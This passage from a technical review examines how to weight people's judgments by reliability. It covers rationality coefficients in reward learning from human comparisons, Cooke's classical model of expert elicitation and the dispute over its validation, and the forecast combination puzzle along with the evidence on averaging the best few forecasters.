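Barnett and colleagues' method chooses whom to ask similarly. For each available person, it calculates how accurate its beliefs would be after each of the two possible answers, then averages the results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It asks the person with the best average. They tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations, where the learner had to find out how much people value cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness. It could ask 100 questions, each to any of 21 people whose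 β coefficients ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 repetitions, it learned more accurately than it did by always asking the most reliable person, asking a random person or always asking someone with β = 1.

The best β fell as learning went on. At first the learner had to find out which features were good or bad, so it queried the most reliable people. Later it had to find out how good or bad each feature was, and people's mistakes became useful.

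The people it asked were more reliable than their coefficients might suggest. Each of the three values could range from −10 to 10, and cleanliness and spiciness ran from 1 to 10, so the gap in reward between two random restaurants was typically about 30. With a gap that size, even someone with β = 0.1 would pick the better restaurant about 95% of the time.

Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner's beliefs converge on the true reward function if people with positive, finite coefficients answer enough random questions. Answers from perfect judges could fail to distinguish between reward functions that rank every pair in the same order.

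All this depends on knowing β and on people's mistakes following the Boltzmann pattern. If somebody picks the worse of two options 27% of the time, the learner will infer a reward gap of 1 if it assumes β = 1, and a gap of 2 if it assumes β = 0.5. If a cook makes mistakes because he isn't looking at the pan, the learner can't use them to estimate the gap. Differences in taste can also mislead the learner. If half the people like spicy food and half dislike it, a learner that assumes they share one reward function will conclude that spiciness hardly matters to anybody.

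### People who are reliable about different things

Using a single β per person assumes that the person is equally reliable on every question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) lets β vary between comparisons, because people pay more attention to some than to others. Suppose a cook judges seasoning carefully, with β = 5, and frying absent-mindedly, with β = 0.5. She values better seasoning at 1 and better frying at 2. The log-odds of her choices are 5 × 1 = 5 for seasoning and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for frying. A learner that uses one β for both will infer that seasoning matters five times as much to her as frying, when it matters half as much.

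Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested how much a learner can gain by sending each question to the right specialist. They simulated four people, each with a β that peaked in one area and fell smoothly outside it. These people compared short clips of a simulated robot, and PEBBLE, an established algorithm, learned a reward function from their answers while it trained the robot. The table gives the average final reward over five runs ± the standard deviation.

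| Who answers each question | How the learner picks questions | Balancing a pole | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody at random | Uncertain about the answer | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| The person with the highest β | Uncertain about the answer | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The person with the highest β | Similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| The person with the highest β | Both combined | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

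Asking the specialist increased the reward for walking more than threefold. The result for the pole is much less certain, because runs with the same settings differed from each other about as much as the two averages did.

The last two rows deal with questions that nobody can answer well. If one cook knows frying and another knows seasoning, neither is a good judge of whether a well-fried, badly seasoned soup beats a badly fried, well-seasoned one. Comparing similar clips keeps each question within one person's area. But similar clips may be equally good, and then the answer reveals little. This may be why the strategy did worse on the pole. Combining similarity with uncertainty avoided the drop.

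Always asking the person with the highest β is compatible with Barnett and colleagues' finding. It is the best strategy when everyone available gets the question wrong more often than the ideal 8% of the time, or when the learner only needs to know which option is better.

Liu and colleagues let the learner choose the question and the person together, with a separate β for each person on each topic. The learner picks the combination that adds most to its information about the whole reward function. In a simulation with 20 people, five topics and a budget of 1,000 answers, choosing both at random left an average error of 3.30 in the estimated reward. Choosing only the questions well reduced the error more (to 1.48) than choosing only the people well (to 2.16), and choosing both well reduced it to 1.25.

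They also prove that the person with the highest β isn't always the most informative, and so suggest that people from other fields could usefully judge answers to legal questions alongside lawyers. The theorem doesn't support this suggestion, because it concerns people who share one reward function and differ only in how often they make mistakes. It gives no reason to think that a non-lawyer would notice something a lawyer missed.

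### When some answers cost more

An expert's time usually costs more, and how much more is worth paying depends on what the learner has to infer. If two options are known to differ by 1 and the learner has to infer which is better, each answer shifts the log-odds towards the truth by (2p − 1) × β on average. This is 2.72 for an expert with β = 3 and 0.46 for somebody with β = 1, so the expert's answer is worth nearly six times as much. If the better option is already known and the learner has to estimate a gap of about 1, the information per answer is 0.41 for the expert and 0.20 for the other person, so the expert's answer is worth only about twice as much.

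Freedman and colleagues also let the learner choose whether to ask anyone at all. At each step, it either acts and earns a reward it can't see, or accepts a penalty to ask one person to compare two items. It plans by simulating future actions and answers, so it can ask now if the answer is likely to improve many later decisions.

In the conference example, the learner could ask three professors with coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the only downside of asking was a day without a recommendation. The team ran the learner 25 times on each of 20 versions of the problem, for 1,000 days per run. The learner earned more than learners that asked questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 days and then stopped, and it estimated the relevance scores more accurately. When it could choose when to ask but a professor was picked at random to answer, it usually failed to find the best conference.

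Both comparisons were rather easy to win. The learners with a fixed schedule relied on the professor with β = 0.01, who picks the more relevant of two papers seven points apart only 52% of the time. That professor couldn't have helped much in estimating the size of the gaps either. By Liu and colleagues' measure, the learner would need about 40,000 of that professor's answers to estimate a gap with a standard error of one point. When the professor was chosen at random, a third of the questions went to one who was guessing and another third to one who was nearly guessing. The experiment shows that a learner should avoid useless advisers, but it is weaker evidence about how to choose between several competent ones.

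A second experiment used medical tests as the advisers in a simulated trial of two Covid-19 vaccines. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62, and their coefficients were 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 respectively. Vaccinating people at random without testing earned slightly more during the trial but never revealed which vaccine was better. The learner that chose its tests found the better vaccine after using only a few.

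The coefficients in this test show how easily the scale of β can be wrong. They are the log-odds of accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%, which would be correct if a healthy patient and an infected one differed by 1 unit of reward, but in the simulation they differed by 7.5. Freedman and colleagues' formula divides the log-odds by that gap. Without the division, even the survey would tell the two patients apart 94% of the time instead of 59%, so the simulated tests were probably much more reliable than the real ones.

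### Which methods need to know β

Most of the evidence for choosing people by reliability comes from experiments in which the learner already knew how reliable they were.

| Method | What the learner must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* | The reward that people pursue during calibration; β is then estimated |
| Poiani and colleagues | One optimal demonstrator, and a limit on everybody else's loss |
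| Barnett and colleagues | Each person's β |
| Daniels-Koch and Freedman | Who has the highest β on each question |
| Freedman and colleagues | Each person's β and fee, although one repeated comparison can give the ratios between coefficients |
| Liu and colleagues | Each person's β on each topic in the theory; past choices supply estimates in practice |

Other methods estimate β and the rewards together from ordinary choices. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) gives each person a coefficient between −1 and 1, where 0 means they answer at random and −1 means they systematically prefer the worse option. This brings back the label-swap problem, because reversing the sign of every coefficient and every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. The learner still has to make an assumption, such as that most people are trying to help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward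 Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates people's reliability from their characteristics, which could help when someone has made few choices.

Liu and colleagues tried joint estimation on PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They sorted the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. To fix the scale, they set every group's β on the first topic to 1, although fixing a single β would have been enough. Fixing all 14 also assumes that every group is equally reliable on that topic, and any real difference there will distort the groups' β values on the other topics.

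The learner then selected 5,000 comparisons, and the team checked how highly people had rated the answers that its reward function scored highest. When the learner chose 50 comparisons at a time, choosing questions and groups together gave an average rating of 69.7, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With 100 at a time, the ratings were 69.8 and 69.3. Choosing only the questions gave 68.4 both times, so on these data, choosing the groups as well added a small but consistent gain of about 1.3 points. Choosing only the groups did not reliably beat random selection, with ratings of 69.3 at 50 comparisons at a time and 69.1 at 100.

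In a further simulation, Liu and colleagues found that adding random upward errors to β did little harm. But the errors affected only which questions and people the learner chose. The simulation didn't test the greater danger, that a learner with the wrong β would misinterpret the answers.

Errors in β may also affect some groups more than others. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimated coefficients could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, so that the learner rarely asks some groups and misses what they know. They suggest auditing the estimates for such patterns and setting rules for how the learner divides its questions among groups.

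## Scoring people on questions with known answers

Fitting β on tasks with a known reward is one way to test people before trusting them. Risk analysts have tested experts for longer, as part of structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining judgments when data and models can't settle a question. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a well-known version, the classical model, in the 1980s. Analysts have applied it to nuclear safety, food-borne disease, melting ice sheets and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020).

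Experts in the classical model answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the client cares about, such as how far the sea will rise. The test questions, often about ten, come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them. For every question, each expert gives three numbers:

- **The 5% quantile.** The expert sees a 5% chance that the true answer is lower.
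- **The 50% quantile, or median.** The true answer is equally likely to be higher or lower.
- **The 95% quantile.** The expert sees a 5% chance that the true answer is higher.

A cook asked how many minutes a pan of onions will take might give a low estimate of 6, a middle estimate of 10 and a high estimate of 14. The cook thinks there is a 90% chance that the true time is between 6 and 14.

### The statistical accuracy score

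The three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the cook's probabilities are right, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). After N test questions, the analyst works out the share s that actually fell into each interval and calculates

2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval adds nothing. The result is 0 if the shares match p exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If the cook's probabilities are right, chance alone makes this number vary roughly as a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The statistical accuracy score is the probability that chance would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

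Suppose two cooks each answer ten test questions:

| | True answers in the four intervals | 2N Σ s ln(s/p) | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cook | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) = 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Second cook | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln 0.444) = 15.01 | 0.002 |

The second cook was badly overconfident, since six of the ten answers fell outside intervals that should have missed about one. The first cook's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions. A cook whose intervals contained all ten answers, with five above the cook's median estimates and five below, would score only 0.55, because intervals that are too wide also count as inaccurate.

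The score measures how well people judge their own uncertainty, not how close their estimates are to the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that an expert whose median was exactly right on nine questions out of ten could count as inaccurate. Exact hits go into the second interval, so the counts across the four intervals could be 1, 9, 0 and 0, which gives a score of about 0.003. A cook who knows very little about onions can score well by giving suitably wide intervals.

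### The information score and the weights

A second score rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, then extends it, by default by 10% at each end. The information score compares the expert with somebody who considers every value in that range equally likely:

information = Σ p × ln(p ÷ share of the range that the interval takes up)

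If the range is 0 to 20 minutes, the cook who answered 6, 10 and 14 splits it into four intervals that cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of it, which gives a score of 0.55. A cook who answers 8, 10 and 12 scores 1.15, so halving the distance between the lowest and highest answers roughly doubles the information.

The analyst averages the information score over the test questions and multiplies it by statistical accuracy. If the first cook always gives intervals like 6 to 14 and the second always gives intervals like 8 to 12, the products are 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 for the first and 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002 for the second. The first cook gets 99.5% of the total weight, although the second gives narrower intervals.

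By design, accuracy counts for much more than information. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three (Cooke 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*). But in the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke (2017) examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the best expert's accuracy score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's (geometric mean).

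Experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs, forms a linear pool of the remaining experts' distributions each time, and keeps the cut-off whose pool has the highest combined score on the test questions. This often leaves only one or two experts with any weight, even when others did well.

In one version, the analyst uses the information score for each question instead of the average, so the weights also vary from question to question. An expert can then reduce their own weight on an unfamiliar question by giving a wider interval, but this works only if experts know which questions they are bad at.

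### Whether honest answers pay

The scoring is meant to reward honesty. Cooke (2016) proves in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* that, with enough questions, experts maximise their expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. An expert who does so expects an accuracy score of about 0.5, however many questions there are. Stating narrower intervals raises the information score by only a limited factor, but the expert should then expect too many misses, which drive the accuracy score towards zero as questions accumulate.

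Ten questions may be too few for this to work. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) simulated people whose stated 90% intervals contained the answer 90%, 80% or 60% of the time. The table combines the resulting accuracy scores with the information scores of a cook whose honest interval is 6 to 14 minutes. It assumes the cook's belief is bell-shaped and leaves out the cut-off.

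| Stated interval (minutes) | Real chance of containing the answer | Average accuracy score | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 14 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 6.9 to 13.1 | 80% | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 8 to 12 | about 60% | 0.13 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

Large exaggeration is costly, but a cook who understood the rules could gain slightly by sounding a little too sure.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts an incentive to be honest on each question. Cooke's proof doesn't establish this, because it covers only average probabilities over many questions. Other scoring rules reward honesty on each question, but Cooke argues that rewarding honesty isn't the same as rewarding quality.

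In one of his examples, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days. Each gives a 5% chance on 100 days, 15% on another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, the share of rainy days in each group exactly matches the forecast. For the second, it always rains when the forecast is above 50% and never when it is below. The quadratic score, a standard rule that scores each question separately, favours the second forecaster by 0.835 to 0.665, although that person's stated probabilities are badly wrong.

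Cooke concludes that such rules are unfit for setting weights, which is reasonable if the analyst will use the probabilities as stated, as a linear pool does. But someone who knew the second forecaster's record could convert those forecasts into perfect ones, so the quadratic score measures something useful.

### The dispute over leave-one-out tests

Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies when all the test questions were used both to set the weights and to judge them. This is weak evidence, because the cut-off is chosen to do well on those same questions. The target questions would make a better test, but their answers rarely become known in time. Researchers therefore set the weights on some test questions and judge them on others.

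Clemen tested performance weights by leaving out one question at a time. He recalculated the weights from the remaining questions, used them to predict the missing one, and compared the full set of predictions with those from equal weights. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least this well about 21% of the time.

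Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's numbers and confirmed them, but suspected that the procedure was biased. Leaving out a question raises the weight of the experts who answered it badly, and the pool is then tested on that same question.

Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert puts the probability of heads at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, and each is weighted in proportion to the probability they gave the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the weights are equal and the pooled probability of tails is 0.5. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pooled probability of tails falls to 0.32. Leaving out any one toss lowers the pooled probability of its outcome in the same way, so over all ten tosses performance weights look worse than equal weights by a factor of (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about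 0.01.

The example depends on the tosses being exactly balanced. If a fair coin produced seven heads and three tails, leaving out one toss at a time would make performance weights look about 1.6 times better than equal weights, although they would do worse on new tosses. For scores that add up over questions, such errors cancel on average, and the procedure is an unbiased test of weights based on one question fewer. The classical model's accuracy score doesn't add up over questions, so some bias may remain, but this example doesn't show how large it is.

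Cooke's own test avoided the problem by splitting the questions in half. In 13 studies with at least 16 test questions, he used each half to set the weights and the other half to test them. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons, which he calculated would happen by chance about once in 800 times. That figure treats the two halves of each study as independent, but they share the same experts. The results still favour performance weights when counted by study, but less decisively. They won on both halves in nine studies, on one half in two, and on neither in two.

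Others, including Lin and Cheng (2009) in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, continued to leave out one question at a time. According to Colson and Cooke, Lin and Cheng found no significant difference over 40 studies, after an earlier analysis of 28 had favoured performance weights. Cooke objects that many of the scores in the earlier analysis don't match the published ones for the same studies.

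### Larger tests and what they measured

Colson and Cooke set the weights on 80% of each study's test questions and tested them on the remaining 20%, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the methods were equally good. Their score was typically 1.44 times as high, down from 3.36 times on the questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42.

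Equal weights did better on statistical accuracy alone. In the 33 studies, performance weights had about 75% of the accuracy score of equal weights but about twice the information. Across the 49 studies, accuracy scores averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. Performance weights therefore did better overall because their intervals were narrower.

Whether this counts as a success depends on how well the combined score balances accuracy against interval width, and it balances them badly when there are few questions to judge. In a study with ten test questions, each split leaves only two for scoring. On two questions, 90% intervals that contain the answer 90% of the time get an average accuracy score of 0.560, and those that contain it only 60% of the time get 0.326. Multiplying by the information scores from the onion example gives 0.560 × 0.55 = 0.31 for the calibrated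 cook and 0.326 × 1.15 = 0.37 for the overconfident one, who would therefore score higher.

On two questions, 90% intervals that contained the answer about 88% of the time would score 0.54 on average, and intervals that contained it about 74% of the time would score 0.43. These conversions are rough because the studies had different numbers of questions and a misplaced median also lowers the score. They suggest that performance weights may give noticeably overconfident answers. An engineer designing a dam might reasonably prefer the wider intervals from equal weights.

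The weights can also be unstable. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions, and Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights using every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them went from no weight to all of it depending on which three questions were left out.

Performance weights do best when somebody in the panel is very good. In the 49 studies, they typically beat equal weights by a factor of 2.0 when one expert received all the weight and by a factor of 1.4 otherwise. When nobody is good, the most weight may go to whoever was lucky on the test questions. In a study of surgery for obstetric fistula, all eight experts scored poorly. Cooke set the weights using one or two questions at a time and judged them on the full set, and performance weights beat equal weights in only 21 of 55 comparisons.

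Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the method improves single best estimates. The plain average of the experts' medians typically had errors 1.65 times as large as those of the median of a performance-weighted pool, and 1.46 times as large as those of the median of an equally weighted pool. They call the first figure a 65% reduction in error, but going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction.

Most of this gain comes from pooling whole distributions instead of averaging medians. In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200, but a few very high guesses pulled the average of the medians up to 533. The medians of both pools were close to 200. The weights account for only a factor of 1.65/1.46 = 1.13, and the team measured that factor on the same questions it had used to set the weights.

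Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. For each question, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members, and they repeated this 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, while chance alone would produce two or three.

This is strong evidence that some people are consistently better at judging uncertainty, at least within one session. But equal weights can still outperform performance weights if ten questions measure those differences too poorly. The paper's argument against equal weighting therefore fails, because it assumes that equal weights can do as well only if experts don't really differ.

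### Letting experts discuss their answers

Some protocols try to improve the answers before combining them. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. In IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", each person makes a private estimate, sees the others' estimates, discusses them with the group and then makes a final private estimate. The analyst then combines the final estimates, usually with equal weights.

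Hemming and colleagues combined IDEA with the classical model. They used data from an earlier study in which 58 people in eight groups answered 13 questions about future monitoring results from Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral would be bleached. Discussion and feedback improved the answers. The team then calculated several kinds of weights from the same final estimates.

| How the group's answers are combined | Median combined score of the eight groups |
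|---|---|
| Average of each quantile, equal weights | 0.14 |
| Pool of distributions, equal weights | 0.41 |
| Pool, performance weights with a cut-off | 0.50 |
| Pool, performance weights set for each question, with a cut-off | 0.60 |

Averaging the quantiles did badly because it makes groups overconfident. If one person's interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which is just as narrow but overlaps neither interval. Among the pools, performance weights again did not improve median statistical accuracy, but they narrowed the intervals by about 10% of the range of everyone's answers. Some groups' best estimates became worse than those of the middle-ranked individual. The team set and judged the weights on the same 13 questions, so the real benefit may be smaller.

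Discussion and performance weights can work together, since discussion changes people's answers and the weights determine how to combine them. But discussion can also make their mistakes less independent, and neither kind of weight corrects for that.

### Test tasks for demonstrators

A company could test its demonstrators in a similar way by including some tasks for which it already knows what a good result looks like. Hemming and colleagues' study gives a reason to do this rather than rely on reputation. Some individuals did better than their group's combined answer, but years of experience, peer recommendations and self-ratings didn't predict which ones.

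A short test can detect only large differences. Cooke's simulations compared a perfectly calibrated expert with one whose 90% intervals contained the answer only 60% of the time. The worse expert got the higher accuracy score 14% of the time with ten questions and 24% of the time with five. A company that tests its cooks on a handful of dishes should expect similar errors, and it should use other dishes to check whether the resulting weights do better than equal ones.

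These scores can't be applied directly to demonstrations, because demonstrators don't state their uncertainty. A recording may show a cook lowering the heat after nine minutes, but it doesn't show which other times the cook thought plausible. The spread over repeated recordings can't replace stated uncertainty, because the cook who always adds the cream too early would have a very narrow spread. The company could also ask its cooks for quantiles, but that would test how well they estimate, and a good cook may be bad at estimating. Without quantiles, the company can still count right and wrong actions and use log-odds weights or β.

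Test tasks must also resemble the real ones. Hemming and colleagues recommend questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target questions, have the same format, and are neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard. They also suggest that at least two people who know the field review the questions. The team found it difficult to write questions whose answers would be available within three to six months, even for the closely monitored Great Barrier Reef. It is still uncertain how closely a test must match the real task to predict performance, and they call for research on this.

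Demonstrators are harder to test in some ways. An expert can answer a test question with three numbers, whereas a demonstrator has to cook a whole dish. How well someone fries may be a poor guide to how well they season, so a company that wants a separate weight for each skill needs several tasks for each. Each task also needs a right result, so the company can test whether a demonstrator burns the onions but not whether they are right to put chilli in the soup.

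## When weighting by expertise beats equal weights

A company that has scored its cooks on test tasks still has to decide whether to weight them by their scores. Economic forecasters have faced the same choice since 1969, when Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining two forecasts. In practice, a plain average often predicts better than one that uses estimated optimal weights. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because optimal weights should by definition do at least as well as equal ones.

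Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the simple average's advantage over estimated weights to estimation error. The analyst has to estimate the optimal weights from a limited record, and the errors can reduce accuracy more than optimal weighting would improve it. The average's advantage may also be too small to matter in practice, as it was in one well-known example they re-examined.

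### The cost of estimating a weight

Suppose two people's estimates are right on average, and the analyst gives the first a weight of w and the second a weight of 1 − w. If w\* is the best weight, the variance of the combination is

V(w) = V(w\*) + D × (w − w\*)²

where D is the variance of the difference between the two estimates. Compared with the best weight, equal weights cost D × (½ − w\*)². Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, point out that an estimated weight is itself random, which adds to the variance. If the record behind it is separate from the new task, it costs D times its mean squared error. Both costs contain D, so estimating the weight pays only if the best weight is further from ½ than the estimate usually is from the best weight.

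The table applies this to the expert cook, whose errors have a variance of 4, and a second cook who is either slightly or much worse. The analyst estimates both variances from the test tasks and weights each cook by the inverse of their estimated variance. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Second cook's variance | Test tasks | Best weight for the expert | Typical error in that weight | Variance with equal weights | With estimated weights | With the best weights |
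|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 2.50 | 2.42 | 2.40 |
| 16 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 5.00 | 3.44 | 3.20 |

When the cooks are similar, weights based on ten test tasks do worse than equal weights, and the company needs about 23 tasks to match equal weights. Ten tasks are plenty when the cooks are very different.

Estimating the weights does more harm if the same data determine both the weights and the estimates. Claeskens and colleagues show that the combined estimate can then be biased even if each person's estimates are not, for example when a person tends to get more weight when their estimate is high.

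Smith and Wallis support the common advice to ignore correlations when estimating weights. For ten people, this means estimating ten variances instead of 55 variances and covariances. But ignoring correlations can give too much weight to people who copy each other, as it did with the expert and her apprentice, so the analyst should check for obvious copying first.

### Ten test tasks and a hundred

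Scores based on right and wrong answers are just as noisy. Suppose one cook is right 70% of the time and another 60%, and both do the same number of independent test tasks. With ten tasks, the worse cook scores at least as well as the better one 40% of the time (higher in 24% of cases and tied in the rest). With 100 tasks, this falls to 8%.

Log-odds weights can magnify such luck. The better cook should have a weight of 0.85, but 15% of the time she gets at least nine of ten tasks right. Her estimated weight is then 2.2 or infinite.

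Picking the best cook from a large group is harder still. If the better cook is one of 21 and the other twenty are each right 60% of the time, she gets the top score alone in only 8% of ten-task tests. Usually, a less accurate cook gets or shares the top score by luck.

### How much there is to gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if optimal weights, were they known, would be little better than equal weights. Elliott and Liao (2025) therefore ask in *Combining Forecasts* how large the improvement can be. Even in conditions that suit estimation, estimating weights for m forecasters from T past forecasts raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T. With seven forecasters and 100 past forecasts, optimal weights must therefore reduce the error by more than about 6% for estimated weights to beat equal weights.

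The first test used forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run since 1968. It covered all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had predicted the same quarters more than 40 times. In about half of these groups, the plain average beat estimated optimal weights on data not used to set the weights.

The forecasters in this survey were similarly accurate and tended to make the same errors. Elliott and Liao then simulated groups with these features, drawing the correlations at random and keeping only groups in which nobody's best weight was negative. In most of these groups, optimal weights would have reduced the error by less than 5% compared with equal weights. In nearly all groups of seven forecasters, this gain was smaller than the error added by estimating the weights from 100 past forecasts. With 200 past forecasts, the same was true of 90%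 of the groups.

Larger gains over a plain average are possible when some forecasters make independent errors and the rest give almost identical forecasts. This is the worst case for a plain average among equally accurate forecasters, provided no correlations or best weights are negative. The best weights are then zero for the near-copies and equal for everyone else. This suggests a simple method called subset averaging, which tries every group of at least three forecasters and uses the average of the group with the smallest past error. The table gives the mean squared error for five simulated forecasters with 100 past forecasts, where no method could get below 1. Shrinkage moves the estimated weights partway towards equal weights.

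| Forecasters' errors | Best weights, if known | Estimated weights | Plain average | Subset average | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent, three near-copies | 1.500 | 1.563 | 1.655 | 1.522 | 1.642 |
| Four independent, one overlapping | 1.250 | 1.301 | 1.278 | 1.295 | 1.276 |
| Random, no negative best weights | 1.463 | 1.525 | 1.487 | 1.513 | 1.486 |
| Random, negative best weights allowed | 1.404 | 1.463 | 1.532 | 1.519 | 1.530 |

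The subset average in the first row did well because the simulation closely matched the search's assumptions, so that result warrants caution. In the last row, estimated weights beat every alternative, which limits the case for equal weights.

 (In the first row, the search must also have allowed pairs, since no average of three forecasters could get below 1.556.)

All of these simulated forecasters were equally accurate, so the only reason to drop any of them was redundancy. Regular contributors to a professional survey may well be this similar in accuracy. Strangers who sell recordings of their cooking probably differ more in skill, so the case for ignoring their track records is weaker.

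### Averaging the best few

An analyst who can't estimate exact weights may still know roughly who is better. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft of work by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, tests a strategy that needs only a ranking. It takes a simple average of the top few people's judgments and ignores the rest.

The data were 40 sets of laboratory estimates of quantities such as temperatures and prices, and about 28,000 professional forecasts of six US economic indicators. The table gives each strategy's error as a fraction of the average person's error. The small groups had two to ten members, and the figures are averages over those sizes.

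| Strategy | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average everybody | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Follow the person who did best last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Follow the person with the best record overall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average the few who did best last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average the few with the best records overall | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Following one person was worse than averaging everybody in all four comparisons. Averaging a few people did about as well as the full average or slightly better. In the laboratory data, averaging the seven people with the best overall records gave an error of 0.56, clearly better than the 0.63 from averaging everybody. No small group chosen on a single earlier question beat the full average in that data.

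The published version, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), covers 90 datasets and recommends averaging the judgments of the top five people, but the best number varies. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes one result from the paper: the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters beat the whole panel, and adding more economists reduced accuracy.

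People who choose which experts to average tend to pick too few. In another experiment by Mannes and colleagues, 80 students used 11 economists' forecasts to predict an interest rate over 24 half-year periods, and only 16 students did better than they would have by always averaging all 11. Students who could pick any group most often picked two economists. Always averaging the two who were most accurate in the previous period gave a mean error of 0.51 percentage points, compared with 0.47 for the top three, 0.46 for the top six and 0.48 for all 11.

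*The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) tested the idea on a much larger group. In fantasy football, each manager runs an imaginary team of real players and names a captain every week, whose points count double. The researchers predicted the skill of 61,635 managers from their results in earlier seasons, then let groups of different sizes vote on a captain in each week of the 2012/13 season.

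- A manager picked at random earned 212 points from captains on average.
- The most popular captain among all 61,635 managers earned about 280.
- Every group made up of the top-ranked managers, up to the top 10,000, earned more than 300.

About 93% of the top 10,000 managers earned less on their own than their group did. Giving better managers more votes within a group added little, so most of the benefit came from excluding people. These groups overlap heavily and all come from one season, so they count as one good result rather than thousands.

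Goldstein and colleagues also derive a rule for when to add somebody to an equal vote. Let a person's edge be their chance of being right minus ½. If k people have an average edge of μ, the accuracy of their majority depends roughly on √k × μ, because the total edge grows with k and the noise with √k. A newcomer with an edge of e improves the vote if

(kμ + e)/√(k + 1) > √k × μ

For all but the smallest groups, this means e must be more than about half of μ. If the members are right 70% of the time on average, a newcomer must be right more than about 60% of the time. With known accuracies and log-odds weights, anybody above 50% would be worth keeping. People below the cut-off hurt an equal vote only because they count as much as everybody else.

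### Contribution weights and accuracy weights

An accuracy weight depends on how well a person did alone. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose a weight that depends on how much the person improved the group:

contribution = average of (group's score with the person − group's score without the person)

People with a positive contribution get a weight proportional to it, and everyone else gets zero weight. For events with two outcomes, the score is 100 − 100 × (1 − m)², where m is the forecast probability of the outcome that occurred. A forecast of 50% always scores 75.

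Suppose five people forecast one easy event and one hard one:

| | Probability given to the easy outcome | Probability given to the hard outcome | Average own score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four similar people | 0.9 | 0.3 | 75 | −0.3 |
| One different person | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75 | +1.6 |

Accuracy weights treat all five alike. The different person has a positive contribution because he raises the group's score on the hard event by more than he lowers it on the easy one. But each contribution measures the effect of removing only that person. If the analyst drops all four people with negative contributions, only the different person is left, and the score falls from the group's 76.6 to 75. Recalculating contributions after each removal avoids this and leaves the different person and one of the four, who together score 77.5.

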